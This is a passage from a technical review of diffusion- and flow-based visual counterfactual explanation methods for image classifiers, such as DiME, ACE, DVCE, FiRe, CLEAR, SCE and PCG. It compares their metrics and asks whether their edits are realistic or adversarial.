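On the smile classifier for CelebA portraits, DiME scored 3.17 on the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure of realism where lower is better, compared with 29.4 for DiVE. DiME changed the label of 97.6 per cent of the portraits, while DiVE changed 44.6 per cent when Jeanneret and colleagues reran it with its published settings. They credit part of the gain in realism to starting from the original photograph, which the older methods had to compress. DiME still redrew unusual objects such as pendants and hands slightly wrong.

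They also tested variants of the guidance on a small set of portraits:

| Version | Flip rate | FID of successes | Average target probability of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.9% | 50.2 | 92% |
| Stopped at the first change of label | 97.3% | 52.0 | 65% |
| Gradient always taken at the original photograph | 70.0% | 98.9 | 86% |
| Gradient taken at the noisy image | 19.7% | 50.5 | 70% |
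| No guidance | 8.6% | 53.2 | 74% |

(The FIDs are much higher here because the sample is small.) The clean image is clearly necessary for changing the label. But none of these versions leaves out the denoising, which is supposed to keep the changes realistic. The third row raises some doubt about whether it does. A fixed pixel gradient, much like the one in a single-step attack, changed the label eight times as often as no guidance, so something in that gradient survived the denoising.

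### ACE: an attack that passes through the denoiser

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, took the opposite approach. Their method, ACE, runs an ordinary attack on the pixels but puts a diffusion model in front of the classifier. Let F(x′) be the image that results from adding a little noise to x′ and denoising it again. ACE minimises

loss(F(x′), y′) + λ · d(x′, x)

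which is Wachter's objective apart from the F. The process has only five denoising steps, so the gradient can pass back through all of them to the pixels of x′.

ACE keeps the Jacobian that DiME leaves out, so the filter weakens the gradient along any direction that denoising would erase, as a generator does in a search over codes. Jeanneret and colleagues chose projected gradient descent as the attack, which undoes some of this weakening. It keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so a pixel whose gradient is close to zero moves as far as any other. They report that plain gradient descent, which keeps the gradient's magnitude, also produced meaningful changes but needed twice as many iterations.

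ACE also draws fresh noise for each of its 50 attack steps, so a change that works for only one noise sample helps little. Kaur and colleagues used a similar technique, randomised smoothing, to generate recognisable objects from a classifier without adversarial training. The fresh noise may explain part of ACE's success.

The second stage restores the parts of the photograph that didn't need to change. ACE compares the attacked image with the original, widens the areas that differ and marks those where the difference exceeds a threshold. It then adds noise to the attacked image and denoises it again, at each step replacing everything outside the marked areas with an equally noisy copy of the original. According to the supplement to *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, the researchers chose the amount of noise so that a filtered photograph looks like the original and keeps its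 label.

ACE's best FID for smiles was 1.27, and it ran 3.6 times faster than DiME. On three pairs of ImageNet classes its flip rate ranged from 47 to 97 per cent, and the researchers concluded that ImageNet remained a challenge. On street scenes it changed a driving classifier's decision almost every time, but the supplement shows that it did so by painting the colours of traffic lights onto buildings. Those edits are visible when enlarged, and they suggest that the classifier responds to such colours wherever they appear, but they don't look realistic.

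Two of the explanations held up when tested on real people. Many counterfactuals that made a face "old" added a frown, so the researchers photographed a person with and without one, and the classifier's decision changed. Others suggested that the classifier mistook high cheekbones for a smile. It did label an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks raised its confidence. These are single cases, but the frown was a visible change to a real face rather than pixel noise.

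The filter, F, is meant to stop adversarial changes. Jeanneret and colleagues varied the restoration stage and the choice of attack, but not the filter, so they have no matched comparison with the same attack on the bare classifier. One of their results bears indirectly on the filter. When they denoised the attacked portraits again in finer steps than the attack had used, the flip rate for smiles fell from 99.8 to 93.4 per cent. They had expected a fall because the step sizes differed, but it could also mean that some decisions depended on details that only the coarser filter let through. An attack run through a filter favours changes that survive filtering, and an invisible change that survives would lower the loss as effectively as a visible one.

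### DVCE: combining two classifiers' gradients

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, wanted explanations for any ImageNet classifier. Their method, DVCE, starts halfway through the noising process and gets its clean image in one calculation. The diffusion network predicts the noise in z, so solving the noising formula for x gives an estimate:

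x̂ = (z − √(1 − α) · predicted noise) / √α

They found that guidance by a standard classifier's gradient through this estimate "leads to very small modifications of the image", similar to adversarial examples. In one case, the classifier labelled a nearly unchanged image of a ladybug a "weevil" with 99 per cent confidence, even though the diffusion model was used throughout.

Their remedy brings in a second, adversarially trained classifier. Let v be the gradient of the classifier they want to explain, and w the gradient of the robust one. If the angle between the two is at most 30 degrees, DVCE follows w. Otherwise it moves w onto the surface of a cone with an angle of 30 degrees around v. The first step is to find the part of w at right angles to v:

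w⊥ = w − (w·v / ‖v‖²) v

The nearest direction on the cone is then

u = cos 30° · v/‖v‖ + sin 30° · w⊥/‖w⊥‖

and the projected gradient is (u·w)u, which DVCE rescales to a fixed length. A step along u always raises the target score of the classifier being explained, at least to first order, because u is only 30 degrees from that classifier's own gradient.

It isn't obvious why the cone should block invisible changes, since u still has 0.87 of its length along v and only 0.5 along w⊥. The diffusion model probably treats the two parts differently. Suppose that v is pure speckle, that w⊥ is a visible feature, and that denoising keeps the whole feature but only a hundredth of the speckle. Each step then leaves 0.5 of the feature and less than 0.01 of the speckle. Without the cone, each step would leave only 0.01 of the speckle. The cone therefore adds a visible change without removing the invisible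 one, and either could be what changes the label.

Here, unusually, the researchers removed the safeguard themselves. Their evidence consists of example pictures, but these cover several cone angles. The appendix to *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (DVCE) reports that cones of 15 degrees or less often gave no features of the target class, while at 30 degrees or more every example had them. Väth and colleagues later ran DVCE with and without the cone on seven classifiers.

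The cone also makes it harder to tell which classifier's decision the picture explains. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) measured the angle between the two gradients while DVCE edited 100 images. The angle exceeded 60 degrees 97.73 per cent of the time, so DVCE was almost always projecting, and the paper concludes that the changes can't be attributed to the target classifier alone. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues had chosen the smallest angle that worked reliably in order to limit this problem. They also tried other robust classifiers and saw only small differences, but all the robust classifiers had similar training and may have learned similar features for a class such as weevil.

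In the DVCE user study, 20 volunteers found meaningful features of the target class in 62.0 per cent of DVCE's images, against 48.4 per cent for the l1.5 method of Boreiko and colleagues. They called 34.7 per cent of DVCE's images realistic, against 24.6 per cent for the l1.5 method. However, the images were explanations of a robust classifier, for which DVCE doesn't use the cone projection. The study shows that diffusion improves on a pixel search when the classifier is already robust, but it isn't evidence about standard classifiers.

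### Cheaper estimates and smaller regions

Later researchers worked mostly on speed and on keeping edits local. Several moved the diffusion into the compressed codes of an autoencoder. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* did this and also replaced the robust classifier. Its method, LDCE, compares the classifier's gradient, patch by patch, with the direction in which the diffusion model itself would move the image to fit the target class, and filters out patches where the two disagree. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) edits only a small region chosen in advance, which prevents adversarial changes outside the region but not inside it. TiME steers the diffusion model with text and treats the classifier as a black box, so no classifier gradient can add speckle to the image.

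*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) replaced DiME's full run to a clean image with the one-step estimate x̂. The number of denoising runs then grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of its square, so 60 steps need roughly 60 runs instead of 1,830. However, x̂ averages over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, so it is blurry when there is a lot of noise.

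The new method, FastDiME, also confines its edits to a mask, which it updates based on where the image has changed so far. It was designed to remove shortcuts, features such as a pacemaker in a chest X-ray that a classifier uses in place of the disease, and these tend to occupy a small area. The paper criticises ACE for restoring the background after the search, because doing so could change the label back. FastDiME applies its mask during the search instead. The mask limits where the image can change, but the denoising still has to make those changes realistic.

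*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses the classifier's gradient to choose which pixels can change. At every step, it lets the noisy image change only at the 5 or 10 per cent of pixels with the largest gradients. A second mask keeps the quarter or half of those pixels with the largest gradients, and only they can change in the clean estimate that goes to the classifier. Everything else comes from the original photograph. The method needs no training, and Guo and colleagues report that it runs more than 30 times faster than the baseline. Most of that gain probably comes from the one-step estimate, since 1,830 divided by 60 is about 30.

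They compared their masks with a fixed mask and with one based on pixel differences. Their own masks concentrated the updates most around the mouth, which supports the claim about locality. But a gradient mask is an odd defence against adversarial changes, because the pixels with the largest gradients are the ones that the smallest l1 attack on a linear score would change. The mask can't distinguish a pixel that matters because it shows a smile from one where the classifier is merely fragile.

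### LeapFactual: editing without guidance

Flow matching, an alternative to step-by-step denoising, trains a network to predict a velocity, the direction and speed at which a noisy image should move to become a realistic one. *LeapFactual* applies this to the codes of an autoencoder, with a single flow that takes the class as an input. In *CounterFlow*'s "lift-and-land" procedure, the flow first moves a photograph's code back towards noise under its current class, which removes what is specific to that class, and then forward again under the target class.

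The flow makes the whole edit, so no classifier gradient enters the image at that stage. There is also no separate safeguard to remove, so the flow has to stay close to realistic codes by itself. *LeapFactual* claims reliable results even where the classifier's boundary differs from the true one, which is where adversarial examples lie. Its main limitation is that training the flow takes much more computation when the codes have many dimensions.

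### FiRe: repeated edits at one noise level

In August 2026, Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, gave up the sequence of falling noise levels. They argue that edits made at high noise spread over the whole picture, while at low noise there is too little freedom left to make a meaningful change. FiRe mixes 60 per cent photograph with 40 per cent noise and stays at that level. A network called Pixel Mean Flow turns the noisy image into a clean one in a single step, with better quality than the estimate x̂. FiRe then repeats the following cycle up to 15 times:

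1. Find the pixels that most affect the target score in the current clean image, keep the largest connected patch of them and widen it slightly.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss and pass it back through Pixel Mean Flow to the noisy image.
3. Change the noisy image along that gradient, but only inside a "hard" mask.
4. Produce a new clean image, and blend it into the original photograph through a "soft" mask.
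5. Stop if the target class has reached a probability of 85 per cent.

The hard mask is the union of all the patches found so far, so a half-finished smile can keep developing even if the latest patch has moved elsewhere. Outside the hard mask, the noisy image returns to its starting values. The soft mask is the current patch with blurred edges, and it determines which changes show in the picture.

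From the second cycle on, the size of the step is

η · k/(K − 1) · (0.85 − p)/0.85

where η is a base size, k counts the cycles from zero, K is 15 and p is the current probability of the target class. Halfway through, with p at 0.5, the step is about a fifth of η.

FiRe made 1,000 explanations of smiles in 6.37 minutes, or 0.38 seconds each, using 1.28 million billion arithmetic operations (1.28 PFLOPs). Zeng and colleagues report that MaskDiME took about three times as long and eight times as many operations. These figures exclude training. FiRe needs a new Pixel Mean Flow network for each collection of images, and training the one for CelebA took 20.4 hours on four processors. FiRe saves roughly 13 minutes per 1,000 images compared with MaskDiME, so it would need to make about 100,000 explanations to save as much time as the training took.

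On smiles in CelebA, FiRe's FID was 0.69, compared with 0.71 for MaskDiME, 3.17 for DiME and 4.18 for FastDiME. Zeng and colleagues also built the method up one part at a time on larger portraits:

| Version | Flip rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| One edit | 41.6% | 27.4 |
| 15 edits at falling noise levels | 90.3% | 31.5 |
| 15 edits at one noise level | 95.2% | 19.1 |
| The same with a mask like MaskDiME's | 93.7% | 9.4 |
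| The same with FiRe's two masks | 99.9% | 4.0 |
| Adding the variable step size | 99.9% | 3.5 |
| Adding the early stop (FiRe) | 99.9% | 2.0 |

Keeping the noise constant and using masks both help, though a mask that copies most of the original back would lower the FID regardless of what changed inside it. Every row includes Pixel Mean Flow, the component that has to turn a classifier's gradient into a realistic change, so the experiment doesn't test whether it does. FiRe also draws its noise only once, so unlike ACE, it could find a change that works only with that particular noise. The early stop improves the scores but brings back a feature of the original pixel search, which also ends as soon as it has changed the label enough.

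### CLEAR: weakening the guidance that opposes the flow

Two months later the same group returned to compressed codes. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, start from a partly noised code and follow a flow-matching model to a clean one in 20 steps. At each step the flow has a velocity v, and the classifier's gradient gives a push u towards the target class. When the two point in partly opposite directions, CLEAR splits u into a part along v and a part at right angles to it:

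u∥ = (u·v / ‖v‖²) v  and  u⊥ = u − u∥

It keeps u⊥ whole and multiplies u∥ by 1 − β, where

β = −cos(angle between u and v) / 0.5

with β limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the cosine is −0.25, half of the opposing part remains, and at −0.5 or below none does. A cap keeps the push from becoming stronger than the flow itself. CLEAR also restricts edits to a region that it updates at every step, and it finally copies the original pixels back everywhere else, because encoding and decoding alone would have altered them slightly.

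Unlike the other 2026 methods, CLEAR has a rule that acts on the direction of the classifier's gradient. When Zeng and colleagues left the opposing part of the gradient in, the FID for smiles rose from 2.18 to 4.47 and the edits changed 2.16 facial attributes on average instead of 1.30, so the rule evidently helps edits change less. When they always removed the opposing part in full, the flip rate fell from 99.6 to 95.6 per cent.

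The rule may not stop adversarial changes, because it weakens the push along only one direction, v, in a space with thousands of dimensions. Speckle at right angles to v passes through at full strength. In practice, CLEAR kept 83 to 89 per cent of even the part of the push that opposes v. Any protection against invisible changes must therefore come mainly from the flow model and the autoencoder's decoder, and none of the tests removed those.

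CLEAR was 2.5 times faster than MaskDiME and 58 times faster than DiME on the larger portraits, and it uses existing models without further training. Zeng and colleagues also compiled flip rates for three pairs of ImageNet classes, all with a standard ResNet-50 as the classifier:

| Method | Sorrel horse and zebra | Persian and Egyptian cat | Cougar and cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 0% | 0% | 0% |
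| FastDiME | 14.0% | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| DVCE | 57.8% | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| ACE (l2 distance) | 81.0% | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| LDCE (classifier guidance) | 88.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| MaskDiME | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| CLEAR | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |

DiME failed on every pair, so its success with smiles was little evidence of how it would handle harder edits. The newer searches at the bottom cross the decision boundary almost every time, but so would an unrestricted pixel attack on a ResNet-50.

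## Whether adversarial changes survive among realistic images

Attack researchers had found adversarial examples with generators by 2017, and two later methods for visual counterfactuals are based on the premise that a generator isn't enough to rule them out. The case for restricting the search to realistic images depends on adversarial examples lying off the data manifold. If all of them did, a good enough generator would eliminate them, and any remaining change of label would come with a visible edit.

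### Attacks on an image's code

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, wanted attacks that look like ordinary data. They trained a GAN with a generator G, and an inverter I that finds a code for a given image. They then looked for the nearest code that changes the label:

minimise ‖z − I(x)‖ subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

The search uses no gradient. It tries 5,000 random codes close to I(x) and keeps the closest one that changes the label. If none does, it widens the range by 0.01 and tries again. One of the networks attacked this way classified 98.7 per cent of handwritten digits correctly, but it classified a 5 as a 3 after the search dimmed the vertical stroke. In a small pilot study, people judged that the digits altered to fool this network looked handwritten 71 per cent of the time.

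This objective does not require an image of a 5 to remain a 5. Zhao and colleagues assume that a small change to the code preserves the true class, but acknowledge that after a large change the image sometimes seems to belong to another class. In that case, the search has found an ordinary counterfactual.

Pawelczyk and colleagues compared this attack with C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method for tabular data. C-CHVAE looks for the smallest change δ to an autoencoder's code that gives f(G(I(x) + δ)) ≠ f(x). Substituting z − I(x) for δ turns its objective into the attack's, if both methods use the same generator and inverter and C-CHVAE doesn't hold any features fixed. These two searches over codes therefore overlap in the same way as Wachter's and Szegedy's searches.

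On the income and bail data, the two methods also agreed closely on which features to change most, with average rank correlations between 0.90 and 1.00, compared with 0.63 to 0.86 between C-CHVAE and the two gradient attacks. Pawelczyk and colleagues also prove that the two outputs are at most L(r₁ + r₂) apart, where r₁ and r₂ are the distances of the new codes from the original code and L limits how fast the output can change with the code. This bound is weak evidence of similarity because it holds for any two codes at those distances, even codes on opposite sides of the original.

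### On-manifold errors that people can see

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured how far attacks move images from the manifold. They knew the manifold exactly because they generated the images themselves, using the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by known amounts. A pixel attack that could change each value by up to 0.3 moved images off the manifold almost at a right angle. The clean letter closest to an attacked image was nearly always the original, so the perturbation's whole length counted as distance from the manifold.

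So far this supports the case for generators. But Stutz and colleagues also attacked the codes, changing each number in a code by up to 0.3. They counted a result as an on-manifold adversarial example only if the original label y was still the right one:

f(x′) ≠ y, but p(y | x′) > p(y′ | x′) for every other label y′

p is the probability of a label in the real data. Nobody knows p for natural images, so for most of the image collections a separate generator was trained for each class, on the assumption that a generator trained only on 8s produces only 8s. These attacks were much harder than pixel attacks, but they succeeded. One removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover. On CelebA, most of the altered faces looked unrealistic because the generators were too poor.

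Stutz and colleagues then trained classifiers on 250 to 40,000 images. With more training data, the test error fell and the attack on codes succeeded less often, but the pixel attack worked about as well. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary test errors, which the attack finds by searching instead of by chance. Gilmer and colleagues' sphere classifier had on-manifold adversarial examples despite a perfect test score, so a low test error doesn't rule them out.

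If a classifier misclassifies an 8 because its tail is missing, an engineer can see the change and learn that the classifier relies on the tail. The image is a good explanation even though the label is wrong. On-manifold errors like this harm counterfactual explanations only when the change passes through the generator and is still too faint to see.

In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to generate an image twice, once with guidance from a classifier that had no robust training and once without the guidance. The two images were almost the same, but the classifier gave the guided one the target label. Augustin and colleagues had seen the same thing with their ladybug.

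Collins and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model moves the image towards the manifold of realistic images while the classifier moves it towards the nearest region with the target label. The image would then settle in pockets of adversarial examples that are imperceptibly close to real images. If so, it matters little whether the pockets lie exactly on the manifold, because a perturbation of one brightness step can be enough to change a label, and no generator is likely to reproduce photographs that precisely.

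To remedy this, they average the classifier's scores over transformed copies of the image, such as rotated, cropped or shifted ones, before taking the gradient. The averaging mostly cancels fragile patterns that work only in one position but keeps visible features of the target class. They found that this made those visible features appear more often.

### Smoothing the classifier

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, blame small local variations in the classifier's score, which occur along the manifold as well as off it. To see the effect, let t measure the progress of a realistic edit, from 0 at the original photograph to 1 at the point where people would change the label. Suppose that the score is

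f(t) = t − 1 + A sin(20t)

and that the label changes when f reaches zero. Without the ripple, when A is 0, that happens at t = 1. With A at 1, it happens at t = 0.06, when the edit has hardly begun. With A at 0.5, a gradient search climbs to the first crest, at t = 0.08, and stays there without changing the label. A ripple can therefore either end the search too early or trap it.

We can smooth the score by replacing its value at each t with a weighted average of the scores around it, using a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15. This multiplies the ripple by e^(−4.5), or about 0.01, and leaves the overall slope unchanged. The smoothed score rises throughout and reaches zero very close to t = 1 for both values of A.

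Averaging the scores around every image would take too much computation. Bender and colleagues instead use distillation, training a second network, the surrogate, to imitate the classifier. The surrogate has to match the classifier on adversarially perturbed images and on blends of two images, with softened target probabilities. Its internal functions also help keep its gradient smooth. Training on perturbed images should make the surrogate fairly robust, so the search again relies on a robust classifier, as in DVCE, but one that learned its task from the classifier being explained.

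Their method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), repeats four steps:

1. Add noise to the current image, denoise it with a diffusion model, and move the image along the gradient of the surrogate's score, computed back through the denoising.
2. Block changes that repeat an earlier counterfactual for the same photograph.
3. Copy the original pixels back into regions that don't need to change.
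4. Stop if the original classifier's score has passed a threshold.

ACE restores pixels only after its search ends, whereas SCE restores them at every step. Blocking changes that an earlier counterfactual already made gives the engineer more than one explanation. For example, if the first counterfactual removed a bow tie, the second has to keep the tie and might remove a hat instead.

The fourth step has to use the original classifier, or the result might not be a counterfactual for it, so smoothing can't prevent every early stop. With A at 1, a search that moved along t in small steps would still stop at 0.06, whichever network supplied the gradient. But an image can change in thousands of directions, and the surrogate's gradient should at least not point the search toward the original classifier's ripples.

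### Whether a changed label carries over to another network

To detect adversarial counterfactuals, Bender and colleagues distil the classifier again, starting from different random weights. They then count how many of the successful counterfactuals change the new network's label too:

non-adversarial rate = flips that carry over / all flips

The tests covered four methods on several tasks, some deliberately built with a misleading cue. In one version of CelebA, a copyright tag appears mostly on smiling faces or mostly on unsmiling ones, so a classifier can learn to look for the tag. The Square images show a square on a plain background and vary in only four numbers: the two brightnesses and the square's two coordinates. The correct label depends on the square's brightness, but the background's brightness usually matches it in training, and the classifier learned to use the background. Camelyon17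 is a collection of tissue images, and in the version tested, all the malignant samples come from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

The table gives the non-adversarial rate in per cent. The figure in brackets is the share of all attempts that both produced a counterfactual and passed the test, calculated by multiplying the non-adversarial rate by the flip rate.

| Task and classifier | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
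|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles, ResNet-18 | 98.0 (97) | 91.0 (91) | 78.0 (78) | 92.6 (75) |
| Blond hair, ResNet-18 | 80.4 (41) | 64.1 (59) | 52.3 (39) | 97.8 (89) |
| Smiles with tag, ResNet-18 | 55.9 (19) | 12.4 (11) | 14.8 (9) | 100 (94) |
| Smiles with tag, vision transformer | 54.6 (32) | 15.6 (14) | 10.7 (8) | 63.9 (42) |
| Square, ResNet-18 | 100 (3) | 28.4 (9) | 36.7 (9) | 96.1 (96) |
| Camelyon17, ResNet-18 | 29.2 (16) | 44.6 (41) | 60.0 (47) | 100 (53) |

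Nearly all of ACE's counterfactuals for smiles carry over, but fewer than a third of those for tissue do, even though it uses the same kind of diffusion filter for both. Success with smiles is therefore poor evidence that a method avoids adversarial changes elsewhere.

The bracketed figures make SCE look less dominant. On Camelyon17, its perfect score covers only the 53 per cent of attempts that changed the label, which puts it just ahead of FastDiME. It comes last on ordinary smiles but still leads on the other four tasks, usually by a wide margin.

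The test also favors SCE, because SCE follows the gradient of a network distilled from the classifier, and the test evaluates the changes with another network distilled from the same classifier. The test is good at detecting changes that exploit one network's particular weights, but faint changes that fool many networks can pass it. Nakkiran found that ordinary adversarial perturbations often fool newly trained networks too.

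### What each part of SCE contributes

Bender and colleagues tested SCE on the Square images without the diffusion model that is meant to keep its edits realistic. Its non-adversarial rate fell from 96.1 to 41.4 per cent, and its flip rate fell from 100 to 48.5 per cent. So the diffusion model stops many adversarial changes, at least for images that vary in only four ways. The studies of ACE, FiRe and CLEAR never tested their methods without the diffusion model or flow.

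When they removed the smoothing instead, only 2 per cent of attempts changed the label. Half of these changes carried over, but there were too few to show whether smoothing prevents adversarial changes. The result does show that the search gets stuck without smoothing, like the search on a ripple with A at 0.5. ACE, which doesn't smooth the classifier either, changed the label of only 3.4 per cent of the Square images.

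Another measure avoids the distilled judge by checking whether the counterfactuals change the feature that matters most to the classifier:

dominant rate = how often the feature changes / how often it really dominates

On the Square images this feature is the background. The rate was 103.9 per cent for SCE, 36.7 for ACE, 7.4 for FastDiME and zero for DiME. It can exceed 100 because the feature may change more often than it dominates. DiME's images had all passed through a diffusion model, and almost a third of them changed label, but never through a change in the background. Some of the edits may have changed the square's brightness, which is a real feature, but most of the new labels didn't carry over to the other network.

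Bender and colleagues also measured how concentrated and how varied the explanations are. They describe each edit as a list of changes, Δ, in meaningful quantities such as CelebA's 40 attributes, and compute

sparsity = 1 − (average change / largest change)

diversity = 1 − cosine of the angle between Δ₁ and Δ₂

The average leaves out the largest change. Δ₁ and Δ₂ belong to two counterfactuals for the same photograph. SCE and ACE had similar sparsity on most tasks, but SCE's counterfactuals were more diverse on all six. For blond hair, SCE's diversity was 75.5 per cent, and the next-best score was 51.9 per cent. Some of SCE's counterfactuals for blond hair changed the hair colour, and others changed features associated with being male or female, which exposed a bias in the classifier.

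The most practical test is whether the explanations help to repair a classifier. A simulated user who knows the correct answers looks at the counterfactuals and proposes corrections to the training data, and the classifier trains again. The gain is the share of its errors that this removes:

gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / error before

Raising accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent would be a gain of 50 per cent, because it halves the error rate. The test images don't contain the misleading correlation, so a classifier that still relies on the tag or the background does badly on them.

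| Task and classifier | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles with tag, ResNet-18 | 37.8% | 3.0% | 8.3% | 69.6% |
| Smiles with tag, vision transformer | 16.0% | −0.4% | 0.2% | 30.9% |
| Square, ResNet-18 | 0.0% | 9.3% | −3.3% | 93.4% |
| Camelyon17, ResNet-18 | 7.0% | −3.8% | 16.3% | 22.0% |

This is better evidence for SCE than the non-adversarial rate, because a counterfactual that changes only speckle can't show the user which feature the classifier should stop using. On the Square images, removing the diffusion model cut SCE's gain to 32.8 per cent, while removing the rule against repeated changes cut it only to 89.9 per cent. The gain also depends on how many counterfactuals a method produces, not just on their quality, and a real user would miss things that the simulated one detects.

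A year later, some of the same researchers (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) wrote in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* that gradient searches like SCE's are slow and often produce adversarial noise. SCE's rules for keeping edits small and varied also fail when two features occupy the same part of the image. The new method changes one component of the image's code and decodes the result, without a gradient search. When it ranks components by their influence on a classifier, it counts an edit only if the decoded image changes the real classifier's label and the intended component has demonstrably changed.

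### Distances taken from a robust network

Zaher and colleagues agree with Browne and Swift that leaving the manifold can't be what makes a change adversarial, since some adversarial examples lie on it. But they don't accept that every distance measure must fail. They measure distance with a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet, because such networks respond mostly to features that people can see. The classifier being explained is a separate network and can be a standard one.

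Let hₖ(x) be the activity that image x produces in layer k of the robust network. The squared distance between two nearby images is

Σ over k of wₖ ‖hₖ(x′) − hₖ(x)‖²

where wₖ is 1 divided by the number of values in the layer, so that large layers don't dominate. A path through the generator's latent space consists of codes z₀, z₁, … up to z_T, usually with T at 10. Its energy is

E = (T/2) · (sum of the squared distances between successive images)

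For a given total distance, the energy is lowest when all the steps are equal, and a path that covers the distance in a single jump has T times as much energy. The path with the least energy is a geodesic, the curved-space equivalent of a straight line. The method, called perceptual counterfactual geodesics (PCG), has two phases.

In the first phase, z₀ is the code of the original photograph, for example of a cat, and z_T is the code of a real photograph from the target class, such as a dog. Both stay fixed for 200 steps while the search adjusts the codes between them to lower the energy. This produces a smooth series of pictures in which the cat turns into that particular dog.

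The second phase releases the dog's end of the path and minimises

E + λ · loss(f(g(z_T)), target)

where g is the generator. The energy pulls the end of the path back towards the cat, and the loss keeps its label "dog". Over 300 steps, λ starts at 0.0001 and grows fivefold every 50 steps. At the same intervals, the method looks along the path for the picture closest to the original that the classifier already labels "dog", and makes it the new end. The final end of the path is the counterfactual.

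Zaher and colleagues compared PCG with four other latent searches on AFHQ, a collection of photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. The semantic margin in the table uses a second robust network. It is the average distance from the counterfactual to its 16 nearest training images of other classes, minus the average distance to its 16 nearest of the target class. A positive margin means the counterfactual is closer to the target class. LPIPS measures the visible difference from the original by comparing the activity the two images produce in a trained network, and identical images score zero. Robust FID is FID, the usual measure of realism, computed with a robust network.

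| Method | Flip rate | Semantic margin | FID | Robust FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 98% | −0.48 | 18.5 | 50.1 | 0.85 |
| Latent search without a distance term | 92% | −0.14 | 23.5 | 46.7 | 0.93 |
| Riemannian search, pixel distance | 96% | 0.03 | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.61 |
| Riemannian search, classifier's features | 94% | 0.05 | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.59 |
| PCG | 95% | 0.74 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.24 |

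REVISE has the highest flip rate and the worst margin. Its pictures get the label "dog" from the classifier while remaining closer to animals that aren't dogs. Flip rates alone would have made it look like the best method. (An appendix gives PCG a margin of 0.42 for what seems to be the same set-up, which is still far above the others.)

### Whether the failures are still adversarial

Zaher and colleagues describe the REVISE pictures they show as adversarial examples. But an LPIPS of 0.85 is a large difference, and a faint speckle would score close to zero. Errors in encoding and decoding the photograph probably don't explain most of this difference, since PCG uses the same encoder and generator and scores 0.24. Zaher and colleagues also describe visible faults in the latent search without a distance term, such as an unnaturally long face and a leaf with an odd spike.

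"Adversarial" here means that the classifier assigns the target class to a picture that doesn't belong to it, whether or not anyone can see the change. The meaning of "off-manifold" has also shifted, because the manifold here is the set of images that the generator can produce. Every picture in the comparison came from the generator, so none can be off-manifold in that sense. The results show convincingly that a generator can draw poor pictures that fool a classifier, but they are weaker evidence that invisible changes survive.

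PCG's advantage is largest on scores that use robust networks. By a distance computed with a robust network, its counterfactuals were 0.31 from the originals, against 1.75 for the next best method. With an ordinary network, the figures were 0.53 and 0.65, and by straight-line pixel distance REVISE's counterfactuals were closer than PCG's. The scoring network and the one PCG uses for its paths are different, but both were trained to resist perturbations of ImageNet photographs and probably respond to similar features. PCG also does best on the ordinary FID and LPIPS, so its lead is probably real but exaggerated by the choice of scores. Asking people to label the pictures would be a fairer test.

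The robust distance may not be what keeps PCG away from adversarial changes. Zaher and colleagues write that it penalises adversarial directions, but their formula suggests otherwise. A robust network should respond only weakly to speckle, so a speckled image of a cat would be very close to the original image. Freiesleben foresaw this problem for any distance that matches human judgement.

The starting point may matter more. The other four searches start from the cat and can stop at any image the classifier labels "dog", whereas PCG starts from a real dog and moves back towards the cat. The choice of dog makes little difference, since counterfactuals from 15 different target photographs were only about a fifth as far apart as random photographs of dogs. But every run started on the dogs' side of the boundary, and Zaher and colleagues don't report running the two phases with a standard network's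 features, a test that would separate the effect of the distance from that of the starting point.

One of the study's tests, with λ fixed at 0.0001, suggests what happens when the pull towards the original is stronger. Only 37 per cent of the counterfactuals kept the target label. On the images where the counterfactuals kept it under every setting, the average LPIPS was 0.05, compared with 0.21 for the usual schedule. These small changes could be subtle edits or another form of the earlier speckle, and the study reports no semantic margin for them.

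Changing the classifier also brought much of the improvement. When Zaher and colleagues ran the latent search without a distance term, switching from a standard to a robust classifier lowered robust FID from 39.7 to 16.6 and LPIPS from 0.89 to 0.41. PCG scored 9.4 and 0.23 on these measures with the standard classifier. It takes 3.4 minutes per 512 by 512 pixel image, and its distance is reliable only for images similar to the robust network's training images.

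Zaher and colleagues tested only GANs. They expect diffusion models to have the same problem when the wrong distance is used, and the pair of nearly identical images from Collins and colleagues suggests they are right.

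## Whether a realistic edit still explains the classifier

Even a method that kept out every adversarial change could give a misleading explanation. Every remedy except replacing the classifier adds a generator, a robust network, a list of attributes or a mask. A convincing picture may show what that addition has learned rather than what the classifier has learned.

Suppose a classifier diagnoses a disease from X-rays, and most patients with the disease had their X-rays taken on one scanner, which leaves a faint artefact. Let a be the strength of the artefact, which is 1 on that scanner and 0 on others, and let l be the visibility of a lesion, which is 1 for a typical one. The classifier has learned the score

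f = 4a + l − 2

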